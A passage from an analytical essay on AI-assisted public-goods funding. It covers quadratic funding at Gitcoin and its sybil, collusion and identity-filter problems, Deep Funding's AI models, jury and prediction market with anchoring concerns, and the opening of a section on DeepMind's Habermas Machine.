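Thach and colleagues, not the language model, decided what a good result was. They instructed the model to maximise either the money spent on approved projects or the number of those projects, and they chose the fairness score, the threshold and the penalty. A stronger model would probably find better formulas for the same objective, but it couldn't determine from the ballots whether a costly project should count for more than a cheap one, or how much total benefit to give up so that the South gets something. If a city asked the model to settle those questions too, its answer would depend on its training and the wording of the request.

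This makes the choice of rule a political decision, which a broker can't make neutrally by itself. If the broker already knows the nine residents' ballots, choosing between the greedy rule and equal shares means choosing between N2 and S1. Letting the residents vote on the rule at that point wouldn't help the South, because the five northerners would get two projects under the greedy rule and only one under equal shares, so they would win the vote five to four.

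The residents might choose differently before anyone had proposed a project, when none of them could be sure of being in the majority. An AI system could help by running several rules on past ballots and showing who would have gained or lost under each. The city council would then have to set the rule, the ballot format, the completion step and the tie-breaking order before proposals came in. Aarau did part of this, since residents submitting ideas already knew which voting method the city would use.

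## Quadratic funding at Gitcoin

In quadratic funding, unlike participatory budgeting, people contribute some of their own money. A sponsor provides a matching pool, people donate to projects they like, and a formula divides the pool based on those donations. Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for free software and other public goods around the Ethereum blockchain, has used this method since 2019. The formula fits on one line and reflects only the donors' opinions of the projects. But it works only if each donor is a separate person, so somebody has to decide which donors meet that condition.

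### How the formula works

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a project receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the donations and F is the project's total funding, including those donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, the project receives $100 and the sponsor pays nothing.

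The formula is a response to free riding. Suppose the nine neighbours who want street lighting each value it at 2√F when the group spends F on it, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. The best amount for the group is 81, where one more unit is worth 1/9 to each neighbour and 1 to all nine together. Without matching, they stop when total spending reaches 1, because any further unit is worth less than 1 to the person who gives it. Under quadratic funding, each neighbour gives 1 and the lighting gets 9² = 81. A small extra donation would then raise funding by nine times its amount, and the donor values each unit of funding at 1/9, so nobody gains by giving more or less.

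The general proof follows the same steps. Let S be the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If someone who has given c adds a little more, funding rises by S/√c times the addition. They keep giving until S/√c times the value they place on one more dollar of funding equals 1. That value is then √c/S, which is their share of the sum of roots. These shares add up to 1, so one more dollar of funding is worth exactly a dollar to the whole group. With less funding, the group would miss spending worth more than it cost, and any additional funding would cost more than it was worth.

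The proof relies on many assumptions. Each donor must be one identifiable person who acts alone and for their own benefit. Benefits must be measurable in money, with a dollar counting the same for a poor donor as for a rich one. Buterin and colleagues assume that society has already dealt with inequality in some other way. The value of one project can't depend on which others get funded. More funding must always help, but at a smoothly diminishing rate, which isn't true of a project like a bridge that is useless until it's finished. Donors must also know one another's preferences, although Buterin and colleagues think the result doesn't depend heavily on this.

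The last two assumptions are that the sponsor can pay whatever match the formula produces and that donors ignore where that money comes from. People who expect to pay for the match through their taxes will give less. In one version of the model, where people can also pay to reduce a project's funding, they stop giving when another dollar of funding would still be worth about two dollars to the group.

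### When the matching pool is too small

As more people donate, the match the sponsor must pay grows much faster than the donations. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) shows that the match equals twice the sum, over every pair of donors, of the square root of the product of their two donations. Ten donors giving $1 each make 45 pairs and require a match of $90, while a hundred make 4,950 pairs and require $9,900.

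When the pool can't cover this, Gitcoin reduces every project's match by the same factor. Pasquini studied its seventh and eighth rounds, both in late 2020. The main categories needed about 12 to 20 times the money available in the seventh round and about 50 to 120 times in the eighth. In the seventh, their pools ran short in less than four days. Sponsors then added 25%, but the shortage eased only slightly before new donations made it worse again.

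A shortage of matching funds also discourages donors. If the sponsor in the lighting example paid only a tenth of the match, each neighbour would give 0.20 and the lighting would get 3.24 instead of 81. That is still more than the 1 they would spend without any match, but the efficiency proof no longer applies.

Buterin and colleagues argue that a limited pool can still be divided fairly well, because every project with many donors is underfunded by roughly the same factor. Pasquini finds that the factor varies. If donors behaved as the model assumes, one more dollar for a project in the eighth round's community category would have been worth an average of $25 to its donors, with a standard deviation of $21. Moving money between projects could therefore have produced more benefit from the same pool.

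### One person with ten accounts

In a sybil attack, one person poses as many donors. Someone who gives $100 from one account earns no match, but if they give $10 from each of ten accounts, the formula gives (10 × √10)² = $1,000. In general, splitting a donation equally among k accounts multiplies the total by k. If the donor also owns the project, they get back their $100 and keep $900 of the sponsor's money.

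A small pool reduces the profit but doesn't remove it. If the sponsor pays a tenth of each match, the ten accounts turn $100 into $190. Buterin and colleagues calculate that a fraudster would then need more than ten accounts to make money, but they omit the unmatched part of the donations, which the project also receives under their formula. With that part included, two accounts are enough, since splitting $100 between them yields $110 before any transaction fees.

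*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies the same trick in voting rather than donations. The voters hold tokens, which are tradable units that carry votes in an online organisation. Most such organisations give one vote per token. Under square-root voting, an account with 100 tokens has only 10 votes, which should limit the power of large holders. An attacker can get around this by splitting the tokens across several accounts. If each account costs 1 token in fees, the best way to use 100 tokens is to open 50 accounts that each hold 1 token after fees, which gives the attacker 50 votes instead of 10. The paper proves that fees and minimum balances can make each vote more expensive, but a large attacker's votes will still grow in proportion to their tokens.

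They then replayed 50 past decisions at five organisations. An attacker who split tokens across many accounts could have matched all the votes cast for 1,172 to 4,039 times less under square-root voting than under one vote per token, depending on the organisation. For Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, the average cost fell from $302.6 million to about $75,000. These are calculated costs, and a visible attack might bring out more honest voters. The figures don't carry over directly to Gitcoin, where an attacker has to give the money away and recovers it only by controlling the project or having a deal with its owner. But Gitcoin has the same weakness, because the square root favours small participants only if large ones can't pose as many small ones.

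### Donors who back each other

Real people can also cooperate to take money from the pool. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, 100 people each give $1,000 to a project that shares its income among them. Under the sponsor's rule, the project receives a tenth of the quadratic total, which is $1 million, or $10,000 each. A member who secretly gives nothing lowers everyone's share to $9,801 but saves $1,000, for a net gain of $801, and the scheme collapses if enough members do the same.

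This protection works only if members can't check on each other. Donations on a public blockchain are visible to everyone, so the organiser of such a scheme can see who has paid and cut off those who haven't. One part of Gitcoin's 2025 round used encrypted votes to prevent such checks.

Pasquini looks at a milder form of cooperation, in which developers give to each other's projects. Suppose two developers have $100 each. If each gives it all to their own project, neither earns a match. If both split their money equally between the two projects, each project receives (√50 + √50)² = $200. But if one splits while the other puts all $100 into their own project, the first developer's project receives only $50 and the second's about $291. In a single round, each does best by breaking an agreement to split. If the rounds continue with no known end, each may keep the agreement for fear of losing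 the other's support next time.

A member of a larger group can profit even if some of the others break their promises. Suppose a developer gives $4 to each of 25 projects, $100 in total, whose teams have promised $4 in return, and the pool pays a twentieth of each match. If 15 teams keep the promise, the developer's project gets $60 in donations and $42 in matching money, for a profit of $2. If only 14 do, the project gets $92.40 and the developer loses $7.60. With an unlimited pool, the developer would break even if just five teams kept the promise.

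Pasquini found that about 20% of the contributions project teams made to other projects in the 2020 rounds were reciprocated. The teams may have agreed to trade donations, or people who build similar software may admire each other's work. Each category had its own matching pool, so strategic developers should have preferred partners in other categories, with whom they weren't competing for funds. In the community category, 71% of reciprocal donations crossed categories, slightly more than the 67% expected if categories made no difference. Among applications, only 56% did, well below that figure. The evidence for deliberate collusion is therefore weak, but the quadratic funding formula rewards reciprocal donations whether or not the teams agreed to them.

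### Gitcoin's rounds since 2019

Gitcoin (2026) reports that its grant rounds have distributed over $60 million. Much of the early history comes from *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (2026), a forum post that its author drafted with the language model Claude and asked colleagues to correct. The Ethereum Foundation and small donors paid for the first six rounds. Cryptocurrency companies and investors then joined, and by November 2021 the matching fund held about $15 million.

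| Round | Matching money | Donations | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, 2019 | $25,000 | $13,000 | 200 |
| Round 7, autumn 2020 | about $500,000 | about $210,000 | 1,234 |
| GG24, October 2025, two quadratic funding rounds | $300,000 | $36,657 | about 1,286 |

The eighth round, in December 2020, had 4,953 donors, nearly four times as many as the two quadratic funding rounds of GG24. Donations had also fallen since GG23, which received $95,278 in April 2025 (Gitcoin, 2026). But GG23 had 235 quadratic funding projects, compared with 78 in GG24, so the average project raised slightly more in GG24.

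Gitcoin itself was shrinking. In May 2025 it closed the division that built its grants software, saying that costs had exceeded revenue for some time (Gitcoin, 2025). By the end of the year it had two full-time staff. Gitcoin's *Transition Stewards Meetings*, notes from a group trying to restart the organisation, list weak demand for public goods funding among the causes of the decline.

GG24 therefore relied on outside teams. Gitcoin describes six areas sharing about $1.8 million, of which partners promised $632,500. The methods included quadratic funding and Deep Funding, in which AI models propose how to divide the money. Giveth, a donation platform, ran the two quadratic funding rounds, one with $200,000 for developer tools and the other with $100,000 for analytics and for standards that help blockchains work together. Reviews of the second round found that money had gone mainly to visible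 tools and less to the deeper software beneath them, which a formula based on donations can reward only if donors know about it.

Gitcoin planned its next round, GG25, for the second quarter of 2026. Gitcoin's *2026 strategy* outlined a single subject area and a mix of grants, investment returns and selective investments. It isn't clear whether the round took place. In June 2026, a post on Gitcoin's forum proposed that Gitcoin shift its focus from Ethereum to the social effects of AI. The matching fund still held about $10.2 million in July.

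### Deciding whose donations count

GG24 had to screen out fake donors before dividing its money by formula. According to Giveth (2025), donors needed to pass an identity check, only donations above $1 earned a match, and a method called connection-oriented cluster matching then adjusted how much the remaining donations counted. The operators also looked for fake accounts by hand.

Gitcoin checked donors' identities with Passport, a service it built that now belongs to another organisation, human.tech. Donors could qualify in two ways. The first was to collect more than 15 "stamps", each a piece of evidence that the donor was a real person, such as control of an established account on another website or a completed identity check. An honest donor may already have much of this evidence, while an attacker needs a new set for every false account.

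The second way was to have a Model Score above 50. A machine-learning model produces this score by comparing a donor wallet's past transactions with patterns typical of real people and of sybils. This saves established users from having to collect stamps. But newcomers have few transactions to compare, and an attacker can make a fake wallet look active for months before a round.

Cluster matching compares which projects donors support and reduces the match on donations from those who seem closely connected, without trying to identify anyone. Ten accounts that all give to the same few projects bring in less matching money than ten unrelated donors would, whether the accounts belong to one person or to ten people acting together.

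The actual calculation is more complicated, but Pasquini's pairs illustrate the effect. Suppose four southerners give $1 each to a southern playground, while two northerners and two southerners give $1 each to a bridge between the districts. Each project has six pairs of donors, so each would normally earn a match of $12. If pairs from the same district count for only a tenth as much, the playground's match falls to $1.20. The bridge has four cross-district pairs and two same-district pairs, so it keeps $8.40, seven times the playground's match.

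There is a good argument for this result. Neighbours can often organise among themselves, but strangers find it harder, so a sponsor might reasonably save its money for projects that unite strangers. But favouring those projects is a judgement about which ones deserve help, and it changes the outcome even if all eight donations come from different, honest people. The South has no obvious way to show that it is a real district that needs a playground, because its donations look just like those of an organised ring.

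### What is known about the errors

Giveth's results post gives no error rates for any of these filters. An overall rate would also show little about the effect on a particular project, because the formula magnifies mistakes. If 20 honest people give $1 each to a project, it earns a match of $380. If the identity check wrongly rejects four of them, the match falls to $240, so losing a fifth of its donors costs the project more than a third of its match. If the check instead accepts all 20 plus five false accounts that give $1 each, the match rises to $600.

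The mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Bennett and colleagues note that proof-of-personhood systems such as Passport exclude people who can't or won't enrol, and that attackers can buy other people's credentials. A project for newcomers to Ethereum could lose far more of its supporters than one for experienced traders. People who value privacy may refuse to connect their accounts even if they could easily pass.

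Buying credentials is profitable whenever an extra identity brings in more than it costs. The developer tools round had about $195 of matching money per donor, though a false account would often add less than this average, particularly after cluster matching. Each project could receive at most $10,000, which also limited what a fraudster could take from one project. Without these protections, a false identity that cost a few dollars could have been a good investment.

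It is hard to tell from the published results what the filters did. Human Passport, as the identity service is now called, was one of the 55 projects in the developer tools round. It had 604 donors, the most of any project, and received the maximum of $10,000. A project called DeVouch received the same amount with 29 donors. The cap explains why Human Passport received no more, but the totals don't show how much donation sizes and cluster matching each helped DeVouch reach the maximum. There is no evidence that Human Passport used its scores to help itself, and the cap left it with less than $17 per donor. Still, the company that supplies the donor check has an obvious conflict of interest when it competes for the money.

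### Who can appeal?

Giveth published the results on 5 November 2025 and allowed five days for review and feedback, after which its team would make the payments unless major issues arose. Project owners could check their payment addresses, comment on the results and fill in a feedback form. The announcement mentions no independent body to hear complaints from donors about scores or from projects about their cluster discounts.

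As a further check in earlier rounds, holders of Gitcoin's token voted on the results before the money went out. In late 2023 Gitcoin replaced this vote with advance approval so that projects could be paid sooner. One participant, Devansh Mehta, objected that people would then discuss the results less vigorously. The old vote would have been a weak form of appeal, since large token holders could outvote everyone else, but it gave critics a chance to object while the operators still needed someone's agreement.

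A person whom a classifier rejects also has little evidence to contest the decision with. If a city refuses someone a ballot because it thinks they live elsewhere, they can produce a lease, but a donor with a Model Score of 48 can't easily show which transactions counted against them or prove that the right score was 51. In GG24 they could collect stamps instead, a useful safeguard against a mistaken model, but only for donors who learned of the problem in time.

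### The dilemma and the operators' reply

Without filters, anyone willing to open enough accounts can take most of the matching pool. Buterin and colleagues write that quadratic funding "simply cannot get off the ground" unless organisers can control fraud. But when organisers use filters, their choice of classifier and settings helps determine who gets the money. An operator could favour a project without changing the formula or inventing donations, either by lowering an identity threshold that its supporters narrowly miss or by defining clusters so that its donors fall into different ones.

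Even an openly announced setting, such as a cap on each project's share of the pool, can move a lot of money. In its twelfth round, Gitcoin set the cap at 2.5%, which by a rough estimate affected ten of 758 projects and moved $414,000 to the others. In GG24, the cap was 5% in the developer tools round and 15% in the other round, where the top five projects received about $52,800 in total. A 5% cap would have limited those five to a combined $25,000 and released at least $27,800 for the rest. Either cap is defensible, and there is no way to tell from the donations which is right.

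Buterin and colleagues reasonably reply that fraud threatens almost any democratic system, including one person, one vote, so quadratic funding isn't unusual in needing an identity check. Giveth also reports that its private, closed-source method of "silencing" suspected accounts made no practical difference once it had applied cluster matching, so it based the results on cluster matching alone. That was a good decision, because cluster matching is a published calculation that outsiders can repeat. To repeat it in full, though, they would also need to know which donors passed the identity check, and they would have to take the Model Scores on trust.

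GG24 was less credibly neutral than the original formula by Buterin's own standard, which favours simple rules with few settings. Someone had to choose its two identity thresholds, minimum donation, cap and cluster calculation. But returning to the original formula would let whoever had the most accounts decide the result. It would be more practical for operators to fix the settings before donations begin and afterwards publish each project's match with and without each filter. The developers of the southern playground would then know whether they lost because few people wanted it or because its supporters had too much in common.

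## Deep Funding: AI models propose the shares and a jury checks them

GG24 used a machine-learning model to help decide whose donations counted. Deep Funding gives AI a larger role by having models estimate what share of the money each software project deserves. The idea comes from *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, an essay Buterin published on his website in February 2025. He argued that people should make a small number of careful judgements and AI should extend them to the many decisions nobody has time to make.

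### Simple rules and competing AIs

The easiest design would be to give a single language model everyone's wishes and control of the money. Buterin expects many groups to do this and thinks it will often work well enough, but he opposes it for institutions meant to last. He says a language model has none of the four properties of credible neutrality. Its training biases it for or against particular people and outcomes. Publishing its weights doesn't reveal how it will behave. It is also extremely complex, and AI improves so quickly that the group would have to replace the model every few months.

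Buterin prefers simple rules under which many AIs compete, much as companies compete under a fairly simple system of property rights. Anyone may enter a model, and the rules reward the models whose answers best match human judgement, so nobody has to understand how a model works.

He calls one version of this "distilled human judgement". *Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by the head of the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods, gives the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but gets through only 100. AI models propose grades for all 1,000, and the teacher adopts the proposals that best match the teacher's own grades on those 100. This works only if the models can't see the teacher's grades in advance, because otherwise a model could copy those 100 and guess the rest.

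### From one pair of projects to a payment

Deep Funding grades repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code. Most programs rely on code from other projects, called dependencies, whose developers often receive nothing. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe a graph with Ethereum at the top, its main repositories below it and their dependencies below those.

The graph needs three kinds of numbers. Each main repository has a weight, its share of the credit for Ethereum, and an originality score, the part of that credit it keeps for its own work. The rest goes to its dependencies, which have their own weights. Yeung and colleagues suggest that the Brave browser might score 0.2 for originality because it builds on Chromium, while the programming language Solidity might score 0.8.

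GG24 assigned $350,000 to Deep Funding. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the operators' status report, gives an example in which go-ethereum, a program that runs the Ethereum network, has a weight of 10% and an originality score of 80%. Its credit is worth $35,000. It keeps 80% of this, or $28,000, and passes the other $7,000 to its dependencies. A dependency with a 30% share of that $7,000 would get $2,100.

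Jurors would find it hard to say whether a project deserves 3% or 4% of the credit for Ethereum. Instead, they look at two repositories and state which is more valuable and by what factor. A contestant called duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, explains how the first contest scored models against these answers:

error = average of (ln(w_A / w_B) − ln m)²

Here w_A and w_B are the model's weights for repositories A and B, and the juror considers A to be m times as valuable as B.

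Suppose a juror thinks repository A is five times as valuable as repository B, and a model gives them weights of 6% and 2%, a ratio of 3. Since ln 3 is 1.10 and ln 5 is 1.61, the gap is 0.51, and the error is the gap squared, or 0.26. A model that gives A and B the same weight has an error of 2.59, and one that gives A 2% and B 6% has an error of 7.33. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 0.6% and 0.2% would have the same error as 6% and 2%.

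Squaring the gap gives extreme answers a lot of influence. If a juror's ratio is 999 and the model's is 10, the error is 21.2, about 80 times the error in the first example. The organisers therefore switched to Huber loss when they combined jurors' answers into weights for the market. Huber loss also squares small gaps, but above a threshold it grows only in proportion to the gap.

### The trial run

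Under the original plan, according to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026), Buterin put up $250,000, with $170,000 for projects and the rest for modellers, and the graph had about 40,000 links. The 2025 trial covered only 45 main repositories. Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding* reports that about 40 jurors made 629 comparisons.

Modellers submitted 30 entries. David Gasquez's winning weights now divide any money that people send to a public list on Drips, a service for splitting payments. The gifts shown on the list are tiny, at 5 USDC (about $5) and 5 CRV, both cryptocurrencies. The status report describes GG24, not this trial, as the first use of Deep Funding to distribute money, so the trial mainly tested prediction.

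Prediction was hard because the jurors contradicted one another. duemelin calculated the weights that best fitted 374 of their comparisons, and even on those comparisons the average error was 4.22, which corresponds to a typical miss by a factor of almost eight.

With such noisy data, the choice of comparisons for the final test could decide who won. The organisers had promised to divide each juror's answers equally among training data, a public test and a private test. A team from Bhutan, innotech-ai, found that one juror had eight answers in the training data and two in a test, while another's were split about evenly. In its write-up, the team called this a failure of credible neutrality but didn't allege that anyone chose the split to favour a model. The private test did expose some weak entries. One contestant in the provisional top ten scored no points in the final ranking.

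The organisers also ran a prediction market, in which people bet on what the jury would decide. Traders bet more than $10,000. Of ten modellers who received money to trade with, five made a profit and three a small loss. The organisers supplied about $44,000 so that traders always had someone to trade with, and got about $38,000 back. They regard the roughly $6,000 they lost as the price of the information.

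### Predicting what donors will do

Gitcoin ran a separate contest on its GG23 round in spring 2025. Modellers had 36 hours between the end of applications and the start of donations to predict how $1.5 million would be divided. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports 11 valid entries. Gasquez won again, with a root-mean-square error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for guessing and 0.034 for the weakest entry. If the error is measured in shares of the total, Gasquez's amounts to $24,000, which is a lot for a small project.

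This is good evidence that a model can forecast a funding round. Useful predictors included the number of contributors, how much each had given in past rounds and how favourably people talked about a project. These are mostly signs of popularity, so the contest doesn't show that a model can identify which projects deserve more than donors give them.

The retrospective proposes using such forecasts to investigate surprising results, to estimate funding for projects that never entered a round, and to replace the real vote if fake accounts overwhelm it. The first use is sensible as long as a surprising result only starts an investigation, because a model trained on past rounds will also fail to predict a new project's sudden popularity.

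Replacing the result is riskier. Suppose a project gets 2% of the money on the donors' list, 3% on the best model's and 5% on a prediction market's. An operator who sees the lists before choosing one can more than double the project's share without changing any numbers. The retrospective acknowledges that no one has yet worked out how to stop operators from choosing the list that most favours their associates. One reader replied that they had seen no demand for simulated rounds.

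### Betting on the jury in GG24

For GG24 the organisers used the market to set the shares. Yeung and colleagues give several reasons. In a contest with prizes, people can enter many models under different names and hope that one gets lucky. In a market, they have to back their predictions with money and can skip projects they don't know about.

Each main repository has a token that will pay out according to the share the jury gives it. A trader who expects the jury to give a repository 4% can buy its token for 3 cents and expect to gain 1 cent. The purchase pushes up the price, which is the repository's weight when the money is divided. The jury needs to check only some of the dependencies. Traders don't know which ones it will choose, so they have a reason to price all of them accurately.

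Gasquez, in *Deep Funding*, asks why the organisers don't pay projects according to the jury's comparisons, and points out that there is no process for testing whether the final weights are good. The first objection is strong for the main repositories, since the jury can compare them directly. The market is easier to justify for the thousands of dependencies, which are too many for any jury to compare.

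The status report argues that a project can't profit from buying its own tokens, because it will lose money when the jury disagrees. But whether it can profit depends on how much other people trade. Suppose go-ethereum's developers raise its originality from 80% to 100% by buying 1,000 tokens at an average of 90 cents. They lose $100 on the tokens if the jury decides on 80%, but the project keeps the $7,000 meant for its dependencies if the price is still at 100% when the operators divide the money. Other traders can make money by selling against them, but somebody has to notice and have enough money to push the price back down.

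### No sign of a payout

GG24's donation rounds finished in 2025. The Deep Funding operators planned to settle their market only after the next round, GG25, which may not have taken place. Gitcoin's results page for GG24 lists payouts in other areas, but only the pool size and the number of evaluations for Deep Funding.

The latest evidence comes from *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a thread for entries to a modelling contest that ran alongside the market. The contest for the main repositories closed on 19 June 2026, and an entrant who wrote later was still waiting for the final ranking. There is no public sign that the operators have settled the market or paid out any of the $350,000.

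The contest showed how easily an entrant can exploit published jury weights. On 3 June the organisers released the weights for 50 of the 98 repositories. An entrant called Achankun, who had spent three months reducing their error from 0.43 to 0.26, copied the 50 weights, gave the other 48 repositories almost nothing and took first place with an error close to zero. A payout based on that entry would have given those 48 projects less than a cent each. The final ranking should penalise such entries because it uses jury data that the organisers hold back, and in GG24 the market sets the shares anyway. But the public leaderboard no longer showed which model was best at extending human judgement.

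According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*, Buterin praised the design in March 2026 for rewarding merit and for using AI without taking control away from people. But he had also come to think it belonged to a "stable era", because it assumes that many people will agree to put a lot of money into one mechanism.

### Who shaped the GG24 weights

In the GG24 funding round, a model made the largest cut in choosing who could take part, but people made several decisions before and after it. The status report presents GG24 as the first funding round in which a model did most of the selection.

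| Step | Who or what decided | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Carry over projects from the trial | Operators, with no new checks | 44 |
| Collect new candidates | Open call, plus experts' suggestions | 201 |
| Select the best candidates | The trial's winning model | 80 |
| Remove inactive projects and apps | Operators | 53 left |
| Add the repository that runs Deep Funding | Operators | 1 |
| Final list (44 + 53 + 1) | | 98 |

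The model's decision was final for the 121 candidates it rejected. They never had a price for traders to correct, and jurors never compared them with other projects. Jurors had tested the model only on 45 established repositories, so there was little evidence that it could judge newcomers. The operators could have checked the rejections by asking jurors to compare a random sample of rejected projects with projects that narrowly got in.

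The same model then set the market's opening prices. Traders were supposed to correct them, but had traded only about $1,500 by the time of the status report, or about $15 per main repository. How far $15 moves a price depends on how much money the operators put into the market. In the simplest kind of automated market, a $15 purchase raises a token's price by about 6% if the pool holds $500 for that token, but by 69% if it holds $50. The status report admits that the amount the operators put in has too much influence on the final weights. The weights must have been mostly the model's at the time of the report, though trading may have increased later.

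A committee of three decided which of the jurors' judgements would count. Its members were Devansh Mehta, one of the round's operators, and Andrew Coathup and Conor Svenson of the Dev Tools Guild, whose repositories were among those carried over from the trial. They were supposed to accept only judgements with strong reasons, a sensible rule that still leaves them a lot of discretion. Suppose two jurors say A is four times as valuable as B, and two say B is twice as valuable as A. Averaging the logarithms makes A 1.41 times as valuable, so if the two projects share $10,000, A gets $5,858. If the committee rejects the last two judgements as poorly argued, A gets $8,000. Traders who expect the committee to do this will push A's price up.

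There is no evidence that the committee favoured anyone, and the status report calls the committee a stopgap and invites suggestions. Still, people whose own group could gain shouldn't decide which evidence counts. The operators could have hidden the names of the projects from the committee, although the reasons would often have revealed which projects they were about.

The operators could also overrule the market. Gitcoin's page for the round allows this in cases of suspected manipulation or high volatility, but doesn't define either. It gives the final decision to an evaluator in one place and to the round operator in another. A power like this is probably necessary when a few hundred dollars can move a price, but it lets the operator's opinion affect the result.

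The operators openly added their own repository, explaining that they wanted Deep Funding to pay for itself. An average share of the pool would be about $3,600. One contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* cut the repository's weight by a tenth because it was contest software and not part of Ethereum's infrastructure. Drips had also added its own app to the trial list. The sums are small, but writing the operator into a funding rule as a recipient breaks the first of Buterin's four rules.

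The operators deserve credit for publishing nearly all of this, since many grant committees disclose much less. But Buterin argued for many AIs competing under simple rules, while in GG24 a single model chose most of the new entrants and set the prices that all other models had to start from.

### Jurors saw the AI's answer first

These choices matter more because the jurors used a tool called Verdict, which showed them AI-written advice before they answered. If the jurors had judged the projects independently, traders could have profited by correcting the model's mistakes. Allan Niemerg, another of the round's operators, built Verdict and describes it in *Lessons from Building Verdict*.

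Jurors first picked the three repositories they considered most valuable from a list sorted by estimated value. One juror noticed that projects near the top got more attention. Niemerg wanted this because those projects would receive the most money and needed the most data.

For each comparison, Verdict showed summaries of both projects. The language model that wrote the summaries was given each project's place in a ranking by Gasquez and four examples showing how to match the language to a project's importance. A juror who found one project more impressive after reading the summaries may therefore have been responding partly to its existing rank.

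Verdict also recommended a winner and a factor. Niemerg calculated these from Gasquez's weights, gave them to a language model and told it to depart from them less than 10% of the time. The language model could write its own explanation, so jurors saw what looked like a reasoned opinion, although the conclusion had largely been set beforehand. Gasquez also made the model that chose the entrants and set the opening prices, though it may not have used exactly the same weights.

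The circularity is greatest for dependencies. Niemerg had an AI system examine how each repository used other code and estimate what each dependency was worth. These weights became the market's opening prices, and Verdict also pre-filled them on the form where the repository's maintainers gave their own views. A maintainer might see 70 dependencies and change the weights of four to seven. The 63 or more unchanged weights would then confirm the opening prices, whether the maintainer had checked them carefully or just left them alone.

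The market can't correct a bias like this if traders can predict it. Suppose a project deserves 2% of the credit, the AI gives it 4%, and jurors who have seen the AI's weight settle on 3%. The token will pay 3 cents, so a trader who knows the project deserves only 2% would still lose money by selling for less than 3. Yeung and colleagues argue that, in general, well-informed traders push the price to the true value plus the jurors' expected bias. They suggest hiding who the jurors are, so that traders can't predict their bias. That may stop traders from predicting a juror's personal tastes, but not a bias towards the AI's weights, which everyone can see as opening prices.

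### Why the designers gave jurors AI advice

Niemerg had good reasons to help the jurors. Few people know 98 repositories well, and in the trial jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Solidity programs. Combined with the other answers, this rating gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding, and the juror could not see this effect.

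Jurors also seemed to exaggerate, although disagreement among them could explain most of the effect. The median factor they stated was 5, but the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a median of only 1.8. Niemerg concludes that they overstated differences by a factor of about three. But suppose nobody exaggerates, and 70% of jurors think A is five times as valuable as B while 30% think the reverse. Two jurors picked at random will disagree 42% of the time, and averaging the logarithms of all the jurors' ratios gives a ratio of 1.9. Both figures are close to those from the trial.

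Showing jurors a reasonable factor could make their answers more accurate if they were exaggerating, but it could hide a real disagreement about what Ethereum needs if they valued different things. Niemerg recognises that some of the disagreement may have been philosophical.

Jurors praised the summaries more than any other feature, and several said they felt more confident. Maintainers found that the AI nearly always identified the three to five most important dependencies, and they corrected it when they knew better. One argued for giving a dependency much more weight because of upcoming work that the AI had no information about. But the jurors' confidence and the maintainers' agreement could reflect either good advice or deference to the AI.

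Even with this help, only about 20 people completed the process in roughly three months. At the time of the status report, the jury had made about 200 comparisons of main repositories, so each repository appeared in about four comparisons. In the trial, each had appeared in about 28. Niemerg proposes requiring every project to supply a juror before it can receive money. That would bring in people who know the code, but it would also give every juror a direct stake in the result, since a maintainer could help their own project by understating the value of its rivals.

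### Measuring the effect of the advice

Niemerg doesn't compare jurors who saw the AI's advice with jurors who didn't. A rough comparison is possible using the 44 repositories that were in both the trial and GG24, because the trial's jurors had no AI summaries or recommendations. If GG24's jurors were much closer to Gasquez's weights on the same pairs than the trial's jurors were, that would suggest anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. But it wouldn't prove it, because the two juries included different people.

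An experiment could measure anchoring by varying the advice at random. For the same pair of projects, one group of jurors would see a recommendation that A is twice as valuable as B, and a second would see a figure of eight times. Suppose the geometric mean of the answers is 3 in the first group and 5 in the second. The strength of the anchoring would be ln(5/3) ÷ ln(8/2), or 0.37. It would be 0 if jurors ignored the recommendation and 1 if they followed it completely. A third group with no recommendation would show how much the advice reduces disagreement, and a fourth could read summaries by a model that didn't know the projects' ranks.

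If answers varied as much as in the trial, detecting an effect of that size would take about 250 judgements in each of the first two groups. That is more than the whole jury had made on main repositories by the time of the status report. Fewer would be enough if each juror judged many pairs under different conditions. The operators would also have to tell jurors afterwards about the altered advice and exclude those answers from the settlement.

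More simply, Verdict could record each juror's answer before showing the recommendation, then let the juror revise it. The difference would show how much the recommendation influenced jurors, but not how much the summaries did. The operators could use the first answers to settle the market and keep the revised ones for research.

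## The Habermas Machine: an AI that writes a group's common statement

Deep Funding's jurors read AI summaries of software projects before comparing them. A language model can also summarise what the members of a group want. The best-tested system for this is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to write a statement that people with opposing views would all endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. So far it has written statements, not budgets, but a broker who turns residents' comments into a spending plan has much the same task.

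### From private opinions to a group statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for groups of about five people. Each person reads a question, such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16, and privately writes a short opinion. The members never talk to each other. Like a mediator who meets each side separately, the system then proposes a text that everyone might accept.

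The Habermas Machine uses two language models. One reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. The other uses each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the 16. The system then treats the predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election.

It counts them by the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other one wins, but sometimes the majorities run in a circle. Suppose the second model predicts these rankings of three statements for the nine residents:

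| Predicted ranking | Number of residents |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| B, C, A | 2 |
| C, A, B | 3 |

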